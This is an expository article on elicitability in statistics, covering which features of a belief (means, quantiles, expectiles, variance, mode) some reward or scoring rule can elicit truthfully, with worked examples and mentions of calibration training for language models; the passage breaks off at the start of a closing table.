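# Elicitability: which features of a model's beliefs can be elicited by a reward

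## Beliefs, reports and rewards

Elicitability is a concept from statistics and economics. Suppose a person or machine states a summary of their uncertain beliefs about something, and later receives a reward (a payment, a score or a training signal) that depends on the summary and on what happened. The summary is elicitable if some reward rule makes its true value under those beliefs the single best thing to state. The mean is elicitable, while the variance taken alone is the best-known example of a summary that is not, as Brehmer (2017) explains in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*. The distinction matters to weather services, economists and bank regulators, and more recently to people who train language models to state how sure they are of an answer, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

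The *outcome* y is what someone later observes, such as whether it rained or the price of a share on Friday. The *belief* p is the probability distribution over outcomes that the reporter acts on. The *report* r is what the reporter states, which can be a number, several numbers, a category or a whole distribution. The *reward* S(r, y) is a number that depends only on the report and the outcome. The reporter does not know y when choosing r, so it picks the report with the highest expected reward, which is the average of S(r, y) over outcomes, weighted by p.

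A *loss* is a negative reward, so maximising a reward is equivalent to minimising the corresponding loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, have the forecaster maximise a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most later work has the forecaster minimise a loss.

A *feature* (also called a "property" or "statistical functional" in the literature) is anything the belief determines, such as its mean, its most likely value, or the chance of losing more than a million. A feature is *elicitable* if there is a reward under which its true value is the uniquely best report for every belief under consideration. If T(p) is the feature's value for belief p, the expected reward under p must be strictly higher for the report r = T(p) than for any other r.

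Both "uniquely" and "every" matter here. A constant reward makes the truth a best report, but it does the same for every other report. It is also easy to build a reward that works for only one belief. For example, if a report of 0.7 earns a dollar and any other report earns nothing, people who believe 0.7 will report it, but so will people who believe something else.

When the report is a probability, or a full set of probabilities, a reward that meets the condition is usually called *strictly proper*. If the truth is always among the best reports but others may tie with it, the reward is called *proper*.

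### One event, three rewards

Suppose the event is rain tomorrow, with y = 1 if it rains and y = 0 if it doesn't, and the reporter believes the probability of rain is 0.7. This one number fully describes the reporter's belief about the event, so p can stand for the belief.

The oldest strictly proper reward comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his complaint was that forecasters were "playing the system": it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His remedy was to penalise the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. As a reward for one event this is S(r, y) = −(r − y)². (Brier summed over both categories, rain and no rain, so his own figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) The expected reward under belief p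 is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(p − r). This is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it, so the expected reward is highest only when the report equals p, which is 0.7 in the example. Multiplying out the expected loss gives p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is 0.21 in the example whatever the report, and the second is the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

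The logarithmic score is ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), with derivative p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). Setting this to zero gives p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, so r = p again. The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only maximum. Both scores therefore have the same best report, but they penalize errors differently. Someone who reports certainty and is wrong loses 1 under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the logarithmic score.

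Another reward that looks at least as natural is r if it rains and −r if it does not. For someone who believes that rain has probability p, the expected reward from reporting r is pr − (1 − p)r = (2p − 1)r. This is linear in r, so the best report is 1 whenever p is above one half, whether it is 0.51 or 0.7, and 0 whenever p is below one half. At exactly one half, all reports do equally well. The report of someone who maximises this reward therefore shows only which side of one half their belief lies on.

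| Report r, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier reward | Expected logarithmic reward | Expected linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.40 |

It is easy to mistake the linear reward for a strictly proper one, and recent work on language models has done so. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) have a model play a 50-round quiz with four options per question. In each round the model states an answer and a confidence c between 1/4 and 0.99, then sees a score. They put a transcript of the game in the prompt before later questions, hoping that the model will notice its own overconfidence. Their main scoring rule is logarithmic, and they prove that it is strictly proper. For comparison, they also try a "symmetric linear" rule, which they mistakenly describe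 as strictly proper too. This rule gives a score of c − 1/k for a right answer and −(c − 1/k) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options.

Reporting confidence honestly does not generally maximize the expected score. If q is the true probability of being right, c is the reported confidence and k is the number of options, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 1/k), which is linear in c. With four options and q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.18 for an honest report and 0.296 for the maximum permitted confidence of 0.99. With q = 0.4, the best report is the minimum, 0.25.

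The slip has some bearing on how to read their experiment, which compared a strictly proper rule with an improper one. Fang and colleagues found only a small difference between the two (an average of 0.011 in calibration error) and concluded that teams could use whichever proper rule is more convenient. The small difference is not so surprising, though, because their method never trains the model to maximise the score, and the transcript also lists the model's running accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident". A model could correct itself from those without using the points.

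All three calculations can be pictured in the same way. For a fixed report r, the expected reward, pS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0), is a straight line in the belief p. The reporter picks the report whose line is highest at their own p. The best attainable expected reward, G(p), is therefore the upper edge of all these lines, which is always convex. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a smooth bowl that each report's line touches only at p = r. For the linear reward, G is zero up to one half and then rises as 2p − 1, so the lines for the reports 0 and 1 are enough to draw it.

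Gneiting and Raftery give the general result, which goes back to McCarthy and Savage. Up to some technical conditions at the endpoints, a reward for one event is strictly proper exactly when it has the form

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

for some strictly convex G. There are thus infinitely many strictly proper rewards, one family for each way of bending the curve. The negative of G is the *best expected loss*, the loss that remains even when the reporter does everything right. For the Brier score it is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

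### From one event to a whole distribution

Both strictly proper scores extend beyond a single event. With several categories, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them, and the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to the category that occurred. For a quantity that can take any real value, such as tomorrow's temperature, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score. The reporter states a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the stated probability of an outcome at or below x. Each threshold x defines a yes-or-no event, and the score integrates the Brier losses for these events over all thresholds. Since the honest probability is best at every threshold, the honest F is best overall. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper for all beliefs with a finite mean.

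The intuitive reward also fails here. Gneiting and Raftery consider paying the reporter the probability density they stated at the value that occurs. Someone whose belief is a standard normal distribution would expect a higher payment from reporting a narrow uniform distribution around zero than from reporting that belief, because the narrow distribution concentrates density where their belief is highest.

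Anyone who has a full distribution can compute its variance, its tail or any other feature. Frongillo and Kash (2018) observe in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that everything is elicitable in this indirect sense, so the interesting question is what short reports can elicit. People also usually want short reports. When they ask an AI system how long a job will take, how bad things could get or how sure it is, they expect a number or two rather than a full distribution.

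When a forecaster reports only a single number, it is important to say which number is wanted. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset and 100,000 daily forecasts of its value. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the data and always stated the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", stated 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower average squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. This happened because the statistician reported the mean, while the best report under absolute error is the median, which for this asset was less than half the mean. Gneiting concluded that whoever asks for a single number must either name the feature or disclose the score beforehand. Naming the feature only helps if it is elicitable, meaning that some reward makes it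 worth reporting truthfully.

If the theory rules a feature out, no reward can elicit it, provided the reward is a function of the report and one observed outcome and its expectation exists. A reward that uses more information might still work. Rewards that depend on several independent draws from the same distribution fall outside the definition, and Frongillo and Kash note that they can work with shorter reports, even for the variance. Rewards that depend on what other people reported also fall outside the definition. Usually, however, only one outcome is available, such as whether it rains tomorrow.

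### Honesty, calibration and what a model believes

A report is honest if it matches the belief. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Under a strictly proper reward, only an honest report maximizes the reward expected under the belief, even if that belief is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

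Honesty and calibration don't imply each other. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and of those that gave rain a probability of 80 percent or more, only about half came true, though the forecasters may have been sincere. A forecaster who knows for certain which three days out of ten will be wet, but says 30 percent every morning, is calibrated because the stated probabilities match the frequencies, yet is dishonest every day. The Brier score still penalizes this forecaster. On Brier's original scale, a constant forecast of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.42 over those ten days, while stating the known truth would have given zero.

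Attributing a belief to a trained model requires more care than attributing one to a human forecaster. One might infer the belief from behaviour, but Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, warned economists that observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. If "the model's belief" means whichever distribution would make its report optimal, then under a strictly proper reward the belief always equals the report, and no model could ever be dishonest. Attributing a belief to the model is informative only if it draws on evidence other than the report, such as the bets the model accepts or its answers to related questions.

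Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem about reports that may depend on an input. A score is strictly proper exactly when its average over the data is best only for a system that reports, for almost every input, the true distribution of outcomes given that input. For a model trained to the optimum of such a score, "belief" can therefore refer to the frequencies of outcomes among the inputs that the model treats as alike. Suppose the model cannot tell two equally common kinds of question apart, and its answers are right 90 percent of the time on one kind and 50 percent on the other. It then maximises its average Brier reward by reporting a confidence of 0.7 on both. A better-informed observer would give a different number for each question, but 0.7 is correct given what the model can distinguish.

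This reading requires no claim about inner experience. It also implies that honesty and calibration coincide at the optimum on data like the training data. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, and a deployed model gets questions unlike those it was trained on. The theory of elicitability addresses neither problem. It takes the belief as given and describes what a reward can get the reporter to say about it.

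### Origins

The theory began with Brier's forecasters. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy characterised the proper rewards for finitely many categories. Leonard Savage's 1971 paper covered how to elicit probabilities and expectations in general and identified the rewards that elicit a mean. It appeared after his death and followed at least ten years of discussion with the probabilist Bruno de Finetti, according to *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006). In unpublished work from 1985, Kent Osband asked which features of any kind can be elicited and found a condition that every elicitable feature must satisfy. *Eliciting properties of probability distributions* (Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, 2008) introduced the word "elicitable". Gneiting later brought this work together for statisticians and forecasters, and showed that a risk measure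 popular in finance was not elicitable.

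## The mixture test that every elicitable feature must pass

Osband showed in 1985 that if an elicitable feature has the same value under two beliefs p and q, it must also have that value under every *mixture* of them. A mixture is a belief of the form λp + (1 − λ)q. For example, if a coin decides whether p or q governs the outcome, choosing p with probability λ and q with probability 1 − λ, then someone who has not seen the coin holds this belief.

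The proof needs only the fact that expected reward, being an average weighted by the belief, is linear in it. If R(r, p) is the expected reward of report r under belief p, its expected reward under the mixture is λR(r, p) + (1 − λ)R(r, q). Now suppose that the reward S elicits the feature T, and that T(p) = T(q) = t. Under p, the report t earns more on average than any other report r, and the same is true under q. Therefore

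λR(t, p) + (1 − λ)R(t, q) > λR(r, p) + (1 − λ)R(r, q),

which means that t is the uniquely best report under the mixture too. Since S elicits T, the uniquely best report is the feature's true value, so T has the value t under the mixture. Put informally, someone who would give the same report whichever way the coin landed has no reason to give a different one before seeing it.

The argument holds for any S whose expectations exist, even if S has jumps or is unbounded. A single mixture that violates the condition therefore shows that no reward can elicit the feature.

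Papers usually state the result geometrically: the *level sets* of an elicitable feature are convex. The level set of a feature for the value t is the set of all beliefs under which the feature equals t. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the segment between two beliefs p and q consists of their mixtures.

### Why the variance fails

If someone is certain that the outcome will be 0, or certain that it will be 1, their belief has variance 0. The even mixture of these two beliefs is a fair coin with sides 0 and 1. Both outcomes lie 1/2 away from its mean of 1/2, so its variance is 1/4. The variance fails the test because the two beliefs have the same variance but their mixture has a different one.

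A reward that elicited the variance would need S(0, 0) > S(1/4, 0), so that the first person prefers to report 0 rather than 1/4, and S(0, 1) > S(1/4, 1), so that the second person does too. Averaging the two inequalities gives the expected rewards under the fair coin, where reporting 0 again earns more than reporting 1/4. But the fair coin's variance is 1/4, so no reward elicits the variance alone.

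The example uses certainties only because they make the arithmetic easy. Brehmer works out the variance of any mixture of p and q:

λ · Var(p) + (1 − λ) · Var(q) + λ(1 − λ) · (mean of p − mean of q)².

The last term comes from not knowing which of the two means applies. If one belief about tomorrow's temperature has mean 10 degrees and another has mean 20, and both have variance 4, their even mixture has variance 4 + 25 = 29. The variance fails the test for any set of beliefs that contains two with equal variances and different means, and a mixture of the two. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) notes that beliefs about a single yes-or-no event are enough to make it fail. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a variance of 0.21, but their even mixture, 0.5, gives 0.25.

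The standard deviation has the same level sets as the variance, so it fails as well. Expected shortfall, the average loss in a given share of worst cases, also fails. Gneiting also lists the sum of two different quantiles, which generally fails even though each quantile is elicitable by itself.

If a feature fails the test, truthful reports of it can also look miscalibrated when checked against data. For example, a forecaster who knows every outcome in advance, half of them 0 and half of them 1, truthfully reports a variance of 0 each time. But the outcomes that followed a report of 0 have a variance of 1/4, so the forecaster looks miscalibrated. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) restates the general result that true reports of a feature are sure to be calibrated exactly when the feature's level sets are convex.

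### The test on a triangle

When the possible outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, a belief is three probabilities that add up to one. These beliefs form a triangle, and each corner is the belief that one outcome is certain. Frongillo and Kash draw the level sets of the mean, the squared mean and the variance on this triangle, with certainty of 0 at the top.

The mean is the probability of 1 minus the probability of −1. Beliefs with the same mean lie on a straight vertical segment, so the mean passes. The variance is the probability of not getting 0, minus the squared mean. A belief with mean m and variance v therefore gives 0 a probability of 1 − v − m². Beliefs with the same variance lie on a parabola, so the variance fails. For example, a fair coin between −1 and 0 and a fair coin between 0 and 1 both have variance 1/4. Their even mixture gives −1 and 1 a probability of 1/4 each and 0 a probability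 of 1/2, so its variance is 1/2.

The squared mean fails for a different reason. The beliefs that share a positive squared mean form two separate segments, one with a positive mean and one with a negative mean. Certainty of −1 and certainty of 1 both have a squared mean of 1, but their even mixture has a squared mean of 0. So no reward elicits the squared mean directly, although a reward can elicit the mean, which can then be squared. Failing the test only means that a feature can't be the whole report. For example, a reward can elicit the variance if the report also includes the mean.

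### Narrowing the beliefs

An elicitable feature stays elicitable when fewer beliefs are allowed, because the same reward still works. A feature that fails the mixture test may become elicitable if the beliefs that cause the failure are excluded.

Brehmer's example is the variance when every belief under consideration has mean 0. The variance is then the mean of y², so the reward −(r − y²)² elicits it for the same reason that squared error elicits a mean. If the beliefs instead share a known mean m, the reward −(r − (y − m)²)² works. The last term in the formula for mixtures vanishes because the means no longer differ. So someone who knows that a measuring instrument has no systematic error can use this reward to elicit an honest report of the variance of its errors.

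The squared mean becomes elicitable if the outcome y cannot be negative. Each squared mean then corresponds to only one mean, so the reward −(√r − y)² for a report r elicits it. Likewise, if an event is known to have a probability p of at most one half, its variance p(1 − p) determines p, so we can elicit the variance by converting the reported value into a probability and applying the Brier score.

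Restricting the possible beliefs does not always make the variance elicitable, though. Suppose a belief can be any normal distribution. A mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal, so mixing two beliefs no longer produces a contradiction, but mixing infinitely many still can. Take all the normal distributions with variance 1, and let their means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixture is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. If a reward elicited the variance, a report of 1 would earn more in expectation than a report of 2 under each of the original beliefs. It would then also earn more under the mixture, even though the correct report there is 2.

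"The variance is not elicitable" is therefore shorthand. Brehmer reads it as a statement about "reasonably" rich sets of beliefs, and grants that what counts as rich enough is subjective.

### When passing the test is enough

Passing the test does not by itself provide a reward that elicits the feature. When Gneiting wrote in 2010, the conditions under which convex level sets guarantee elicitability were still an open question. For features that are single numbers, the answer came from *identification functions*, another of Osband's ideas. An identification function V(r, y) depends on the report r and the outcome y, and its expected value is zero exactly when the report is the feature's true value. For the mean, V(r, y) = r − y works, since its expected value is r minus the mean. For the median of a continuous quantity, V can be 1/2 if y is at or below r and −1/2 otherwise, so its expected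 value is the probability that y is at or below r, minus 1/2.

In both examples the expected value of V is positive when the report is too high and negative when it is too low. The literature calls such a V *oriented*. Econometricians call identification functions *moment functions*, and *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) points out that they allow estimation without a loss function, by finding the r at which the average of V over the data is zero.

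For a fixed r, the expected value of V is linear in the belief, so the beliefs for which it is zero form a flat slice through the set of all beliefs. On the triangle, this slice is a straight segment. Any feature with an identification function therefore passes the mixture test.

Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, proved that under certain conditions one can also go the other way. The beliefs they consider are all the distributions with a bounded density relative to one fixed finite measure. (On a bounded interval, this means all ordinary bounded densities.) The feature must be a single real number and must satisfy two requirements:

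- It is continuous, so that a small enough change in the belief, measured by total variation, changes the feature only a little.
- It is nowhere locally constant. From any belief whose value is not at the end of the feature's range, some arbitrarily small change to the density raises the feature and another lowers it.

For such a feature, three properties are equivalent: its level sets are convex, it has a bounded identification function, and it is elicitable.

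The hard step is getting from convex level sets to an identification function. Steinwart and colleagues first show that the beliefs with a value below t form a convex set, as do the beliefs with a value above t. If p and q have the same value below t, any mixture of them has that value too. If q's value is the higher of the two and some mixture of p and q had a value of t or more, then by continuity some belief between p and that mixture would have the same value as q. The mixture would then lie between two beliefs with equal values but have a higher value itself, which is impossible when level sets are convex. A version of the Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a flat surface that separates the two convex sets, and its coefficients, one for each outcome, are the values of V(t, y).

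This has to be done for every t, and the resulting functions must fit together well enough that V can be integrated over t. Nicolas Lambert had proved the theorem for finitely many outcomes. In 2012 he tried to extend it to infinitely many, but Steinwart and colleagues found an error in this step. His argument needed certain limits of identification functions to keep their size, which holds in finitely many dimensions but usually fails in infinitely many. Steinwart and colleagues could not repair the argument, so they found a different one.

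### From an identification function to a reward

Given an oriented identification function, a reward follows by integration:

S(r, y) = −∫ w(x)V(x, y) dx + κ(y), with x running from a fixed starting point r₀ to r.

Here w is any positive weight, and κ is any function of the outcome alone, so it doesn't affect which report is best. If two reports r₁ < r₂ are both above the true value, the expected reward of r₂ minus that of r₁ is −∫ w(x)v(x) dx from r₁ to r₂, where v(x) is the expected value of V(x, y). Since v(x) is positive above the true value, r₂ earns less. Below the true value v(x) is negative, so the report farther from the truth again earns less. The expected reward therefore keeps falling as the report moves away from the truth in either direction, which is more than elicitability requires.

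The Brier and logarithmic scores for the probability of rain, both strictly proper, come from the same identification function, V(x, y) = x − y. With the constant weight w(x) = 2, the integral gives the Brier reward −(r − y)², apart from a term that depends only on y. With w(x) = 1/(x(1 − x)), the integrand is −1/x if it rains and 1/(1 − x) if it does not, so the reward is ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not, up to a constant. The weight determines how heavily the score penalizes an error at each point on the scale. At a probability of 0.5 the logarithmic weight is 4, twice the Brier weight, but at 0.99 it is about 101. For the median, a constant weight of 1 gives half the absolute error as a loss.

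The recipe also yields essentially all the rewards there are. Gneiting gives a short derivation of this fact, which he calls Osband's principle. Consider a belief under which only the outcomes a and b are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p such that the feature's true value is x. If S is smooth in the report and S′ is its derivative, the expected derivative must be zero at the best report:

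pS′(x, a) + (1 − p)S′(x, b) = 0.

By definition, pV(x, a) + (1 − p)V(x, b) = 0 as well, so S′(x, a)/V(x, a) = S′(x, b)/V(x, b). This is true for every pair of outcomes, so the ratio of S′ to V can depend only on x. That ratio is the weight, up to sign. Steinwart and colleagues prove a rigorous version for rewards that change at a bounded rate as the report changes and whose expectation falls as the report moves away from the truth.

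This freedom to choose the weight is useful in machine learning because convex losses are much easier to minimise. *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties* (Finocchiaro and Frongillo, 2018) shows that, with finitely many outcomes, essentially every elicitable real-valued feature has a weight that makes the loss convex in the report. The proof assumes some smoothness and constructs the weight explicitly.

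The theorem does not extend to features that consist of several numbers. Brehmer cites Frongillo and Kash's example of such a feature that has convex level sets but is not elicitable, and adds that sufficient conditions for features of this kind were still unknown in 2017. Convex level sets are also not enough for features that take only finitely many values, according to *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*.

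### The mode

The mode is the most likely outcome. If there are finitely many possible answers, a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one elicits it. The expected reward of a guess is the probability that it is correct, so the best guess is the most likely answer, provided there is no tie. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, note that this is essentially the only reward that elicits the mode when the outcome is a count, whereas many different rewards elicit the mean or the median.

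For a continuous quantity, such as the time a job will take, the mode is the point where the density is highest. Paying for an exactly correct guess is useless because every exact value has probability zero. The mode passes the mixture test, because if two densities both peak at x, so does any weighted average of them. But Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that no reward elicits the mode when the belief can have any density. The mode was the first feature known to pass the mixture test without being elicitable.

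Heinrich's proof relies on peaks that are very tall but contain hardly any probability. In one version of the argument, suppose S elicits the mode, and take a density that peaks at 0 with height M and is zero in the neighbourhood of 5. Reporting 0 then beats reporting 5 by some margin d. Now move a small share ε of the probability into a triangular spike of width δ centred on 5. The spike's height is 2ε/δ, so if ε = Mδ, it is twice as tall as the original peak and the mode jumps to 5. Reporting 5 must now earn more than reporting 0, so the spike has to make up a deficit of almost d. But it can contribute at most 2M times the integral of |S(5, y) − S(0, y)| over its width, and this shrinks to zero as the spike narrows. With a narrow enough spike, 0 is still the better report even though the mode is 5.

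The example also shows that the mode is not continuous, since moving a tiny share of the probability can shift it by any distance. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues therefore does not apply to it.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler call the practical relevance of the original result questionable because real forecasts rarely involve such spikes. They then show that the mode is not elicitable even if every belief has a continuous density with only one local peak. Their proof uses nearly flat densities instead of spikes. For any two points x₁ and x₂ inside an interval, densities with their only peak at x₁ can come as close as one likes to the uniform distribution on the interval, and so can densities with their only peak at x₂. If a reward S elicits the mode, x₁ is the better report under all the densities of the first kind, so under the uniform distribution it earns at least as much as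 x₂. The densities of the second kind give the reverse, so the two reports earn the same. This holds for every interval that contains both points, from which they deduce that S(x₁, y) = S(x₂, y) for almost every y. The reward then hardly depends on the report, so it cannot elicit anything. By a similar argument, the mode has no identification function on these beliefs.

The variance can be recovered from a report of two numbers, but Dearborn and Frongillo (2019) proved in *On the indirect elicitability of the mode and modal interval* that the mode cannot be recovered from any finite list of numbers that has an identification function. For a list of k numbers, they build a belief out of more than k + 1 separate bumps of similar height. Keeping the list's values fixed imposes k linear equations on the heights of the bumps. There are more heights than equations, so one can make a different bump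 the tallest without changing any number on the list. Two beliefs with different modes then produce the same report. The result still holds if the beliefs are restricted to mixtures of normal distributions with a common variance. Some restriction on the list is necessary because, as Frongillo and Kash observe, a single real number can in principle encode a whole distribution.

A common substitute for the mode is the midpoint of the interval of fixed width 2ε that contains the most probability. Where this midpoint is unique, it can be elicited by a reward of 1 if the outcome falls within ε of the report and 0 otherwise. As ε shrinks, the midpoint approaches the mode. Heinrich tested this substitute on simulated data from a mixture of normal distributions with two peaks of different heights, using six values of ε from 0.5 down to 0.001 and 1,000 trials for each. For every ε, the estimate landed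 closer to the higher peak than to the lower one in at most 438 trials, and it did worse when ε was below 0.1. Dearborn and Frongillo repeated the comparison with the true midpoint as the target, and the estimate usually missed that as well. The results were therefore poor at least partly because the midpoint is hard to estimate from a sample, even though a simple reward elicits it.

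## Single numbers that a reward can elicit: means, quantiles and expectiles

The mean, quantiles and expectiles of a belief all have oriented identification functions, so rewards can elicit them. Statisticians have also worked out the whole family of rewards that elicit each one, though they usually state the results in terms of losses.

Suppose a repair will cost 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The mean cost is 10, the median is 0, the 95% quantile is 100 and the 0.9-expectile is 50.

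### Means

The simplest loss for the mean is squared error, (r − y)². For the repair, the expected loss of a report r is

0.9r² + 0.1(100 − r)² = 900 + (r − 10)²,

which is lowest at r = 10. For any belief with mean m, the expected loss is the variance, which the report cannot change, plus (r − m)². Its derivative, 2(r − m), is zero only at the mean.

Many other losses work too. Savage found that, under mild conditions, they are exactly the losses of the form

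L(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r)

with φ convex. Statisticians call them *Bregman losses*. To picture one, draw the curve φ and its tangent line at the report r. The loss is the height of the curve above the tangent at the outcome y. Taking φ(t) = t² gives squared error.

Because the tangent at r is a straight line, its expected height at the outcome equals its height at the mean m, whatever the belief's other features. The expected loss from reporting r therefore exceeds the expected loss from reporting m by φ(m) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(m − r), which is the curve's height above this tangent, measured at m. If φ is strictly convex, this difference is positive for every report other than m. When φ is smooth, the derivative of the expected loss is φ″(r)(r − m). This is the derivative for squared error with a different weight, so it is also zero at the mean.

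Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference between report and outcome. For positive quantities, Gneiting lists several Bregman losses that put more weight on relative errors. One is y/r − ln(y/r) − 1, which researchers who study volatile asset prices call QLIKE. Another is y ln(y/r) − y + r, which is used to fit counts to a Poisson distribution. This Poisson loss also works when the outcome is 0, if 0 ln 0 counts as 0. In the repair example, its expected value is r − 10 ln r plus a constant. The derivative, 1 − 10/r, is zero at r = 10, so the best report is again 10.

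Gneiting's version of Savage's theorem assumes that the loss is never negative, is zero when the report equals the outcome, and is continuous in the report. It also assumes that the loss has a continuous derivative with respect to the report, except possibly where the report equals the outcome. Among such losses, only the Bregman losses make the mean a best report for every belief confined to a bounded range. For the mean to be the only best report, the convex function φ that defines the Bregman loss must be strictly convex, and the means of the outcome y and of φ(y) must be finite.

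The last condition matters for quantities with very heavy tails. If a belief has a finite mean but an infinite variance, every report has an infinite expected squared error, so all reports tie. Brehmer shows that dropping the term φ(y), which does not depend on the report, fixes this. Squared error then becomes r² − 2ry, whose expectation is finite whenever the mean is finite and is still lowest when the report is the mean.

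### Quantiles

A value x is an α-quantile if the probability of an outcome below x is at most α and the probability of an outcome at or below x is at least α. The median is the case α = 0.5. The simplest loss for a quantile is the *pinball loss*:

- α(y − r) if the outcome is at or above the report;
- (1 − α)(r − y) if the outcome is below the report.

For the 95% quantile, the pinball loss penalizes each unit of underestimation 19 times as heavily as a unit of overestimation. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

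To see why it works, consider raising the report slightly. This adds to the loss at rate 1 − α if the outcome is below the report, and reduces it at rate α if the outcome is above. If F(r) is the probability of an outcome at or below r and the belief is continuous, the derivative of the expected loss is

(1 − α)F(r) − α(1 − F(r)) = F(r) − α.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the report r is zero when F(r) = α. The belief about the repair has jumps, so the derivative may change sign without ever being zero. At the 95% level, the expected loss is 9.5 − 0.05r for reports between 0 and 100 and rises after that, so the best report is 100.

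At the 90% level the expected loss is 0.09r + 0.09(100 − r), which is 9 for every report r from 0 to 100. All these values are 90% quantiles by the definition. In general, a quantile is a set of values, and eliciting it means that the best reports are exactly the members of the set. A small change in probability can also move a quantile a long way. If the probability of the high repair cost is 0.09 instead of 0.1, the only 90% quantile is 0, and if it is 0.11, the only one is 100.

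The full family of losses for the α-quantile comes from applying the pinball loss to transformed values. With 1(r ≥ y) equal to 1 if the report is at least the outcome and 0 otherwise, it is

L(r, y) = (1(r ≥ y) − α)(g(r) − g(y)),

where g never decreases. Gneiting credits this result to Thomson and Saerens and calls these losses "generalized piecewise linear". The regularity conditions on the loss are the same as for the mean. For strictness, g must be strictly increasing and g(y) must have a finite expectation. Since g can be bounded, quantiles are elicitable even for beliefs that have no finite mean.

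The transformation is harmless for quantiles because it preserves the order of outcomes. The median of ln y, for example, is the logarithm of the median of y. This does not hold for means. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* notes that squared error between logarithms elicits the geometric mean. Someone who takes logarithms to compress a wide range of outcomes can therefore still elicit a quantile, but squared error will elicit the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean.

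The pinball loss is widely used to train forecasting models. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a time-series model that predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and minimises the average of their pinball losses. Quantile outputs are now standard among leading time-series models. An imperfect model trained this way can still put its 60% quantile below its 50% quantile, so Toto sorts the predictions afterwards. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) applies the pinball loss to numbers sampled from a language model. The outcome y is one of the model's own answers, so the predictor estimates the quantiles of those answers, not of the quantity the question is about.

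### Expectiles

The τ-expectile is the value r at which the average shortfall and the average excess balance, once they have the weights τ and 1 − τ:

τ · E[max(y − r, 0)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(r − y, 0)].

Here E is the expectation under the belief. The simplest loss is squared error with the same asymmetric weights. It equals τ(y − r)² if the outcome y is above the report r, and (1 − τ)(r − y)² otherwise. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to r is twice the right side of the balance equation minus twice the left side, so it is zero exactly at the expectile. When τ = 0.5, the weights are equal and the expectile is the mean.

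For the repair and τ = 0.9, the equation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (100 − r) = 0.1 × 0.9 × r, which gives r = 50. A quantile depends on how often the outcome falls on each side of it, while an expectile also depends on how far away it falls. If the high cost is 1,000 instead of 100, the median remains 0 but the 0.9-expectile rises to 500.

Gneiting proved that the full family consists of Bregman losses with asymmetric weights:

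L(r, y) = |1(r ≥ y) − τ| · (φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r)).

The regularity conditions are those for the mean, including a finite mean and, for strictness, a strictly convex φ with a finite expected value. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) builds more general losses by multiplying an increasing convex function of the size of the error by a weight that may depend on its direction. The pinball loss and the asymmetric squared error both have this form, and other choices of function and weight give further elicitable features.

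Expectiles long seemed to lack an intuitive meaning. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives them one using taxation. Suppose an investor can pay a fixed price for an uncertain revenue, the state taxes profits at 50 percent, and losses are not deductible. The investor then gains on average only if the 1/3-expectile of the revenue exceeds the price. If losses are fully deductible, the mean must exceed the price instead. Expectiles also serve as measures of financial risk.

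### What "your estimate" means

If someone asks for "your estimate" of the repair cost and names no feature, the loss decides what the best answer is.

| Loss | Best report for the repair |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 10 |
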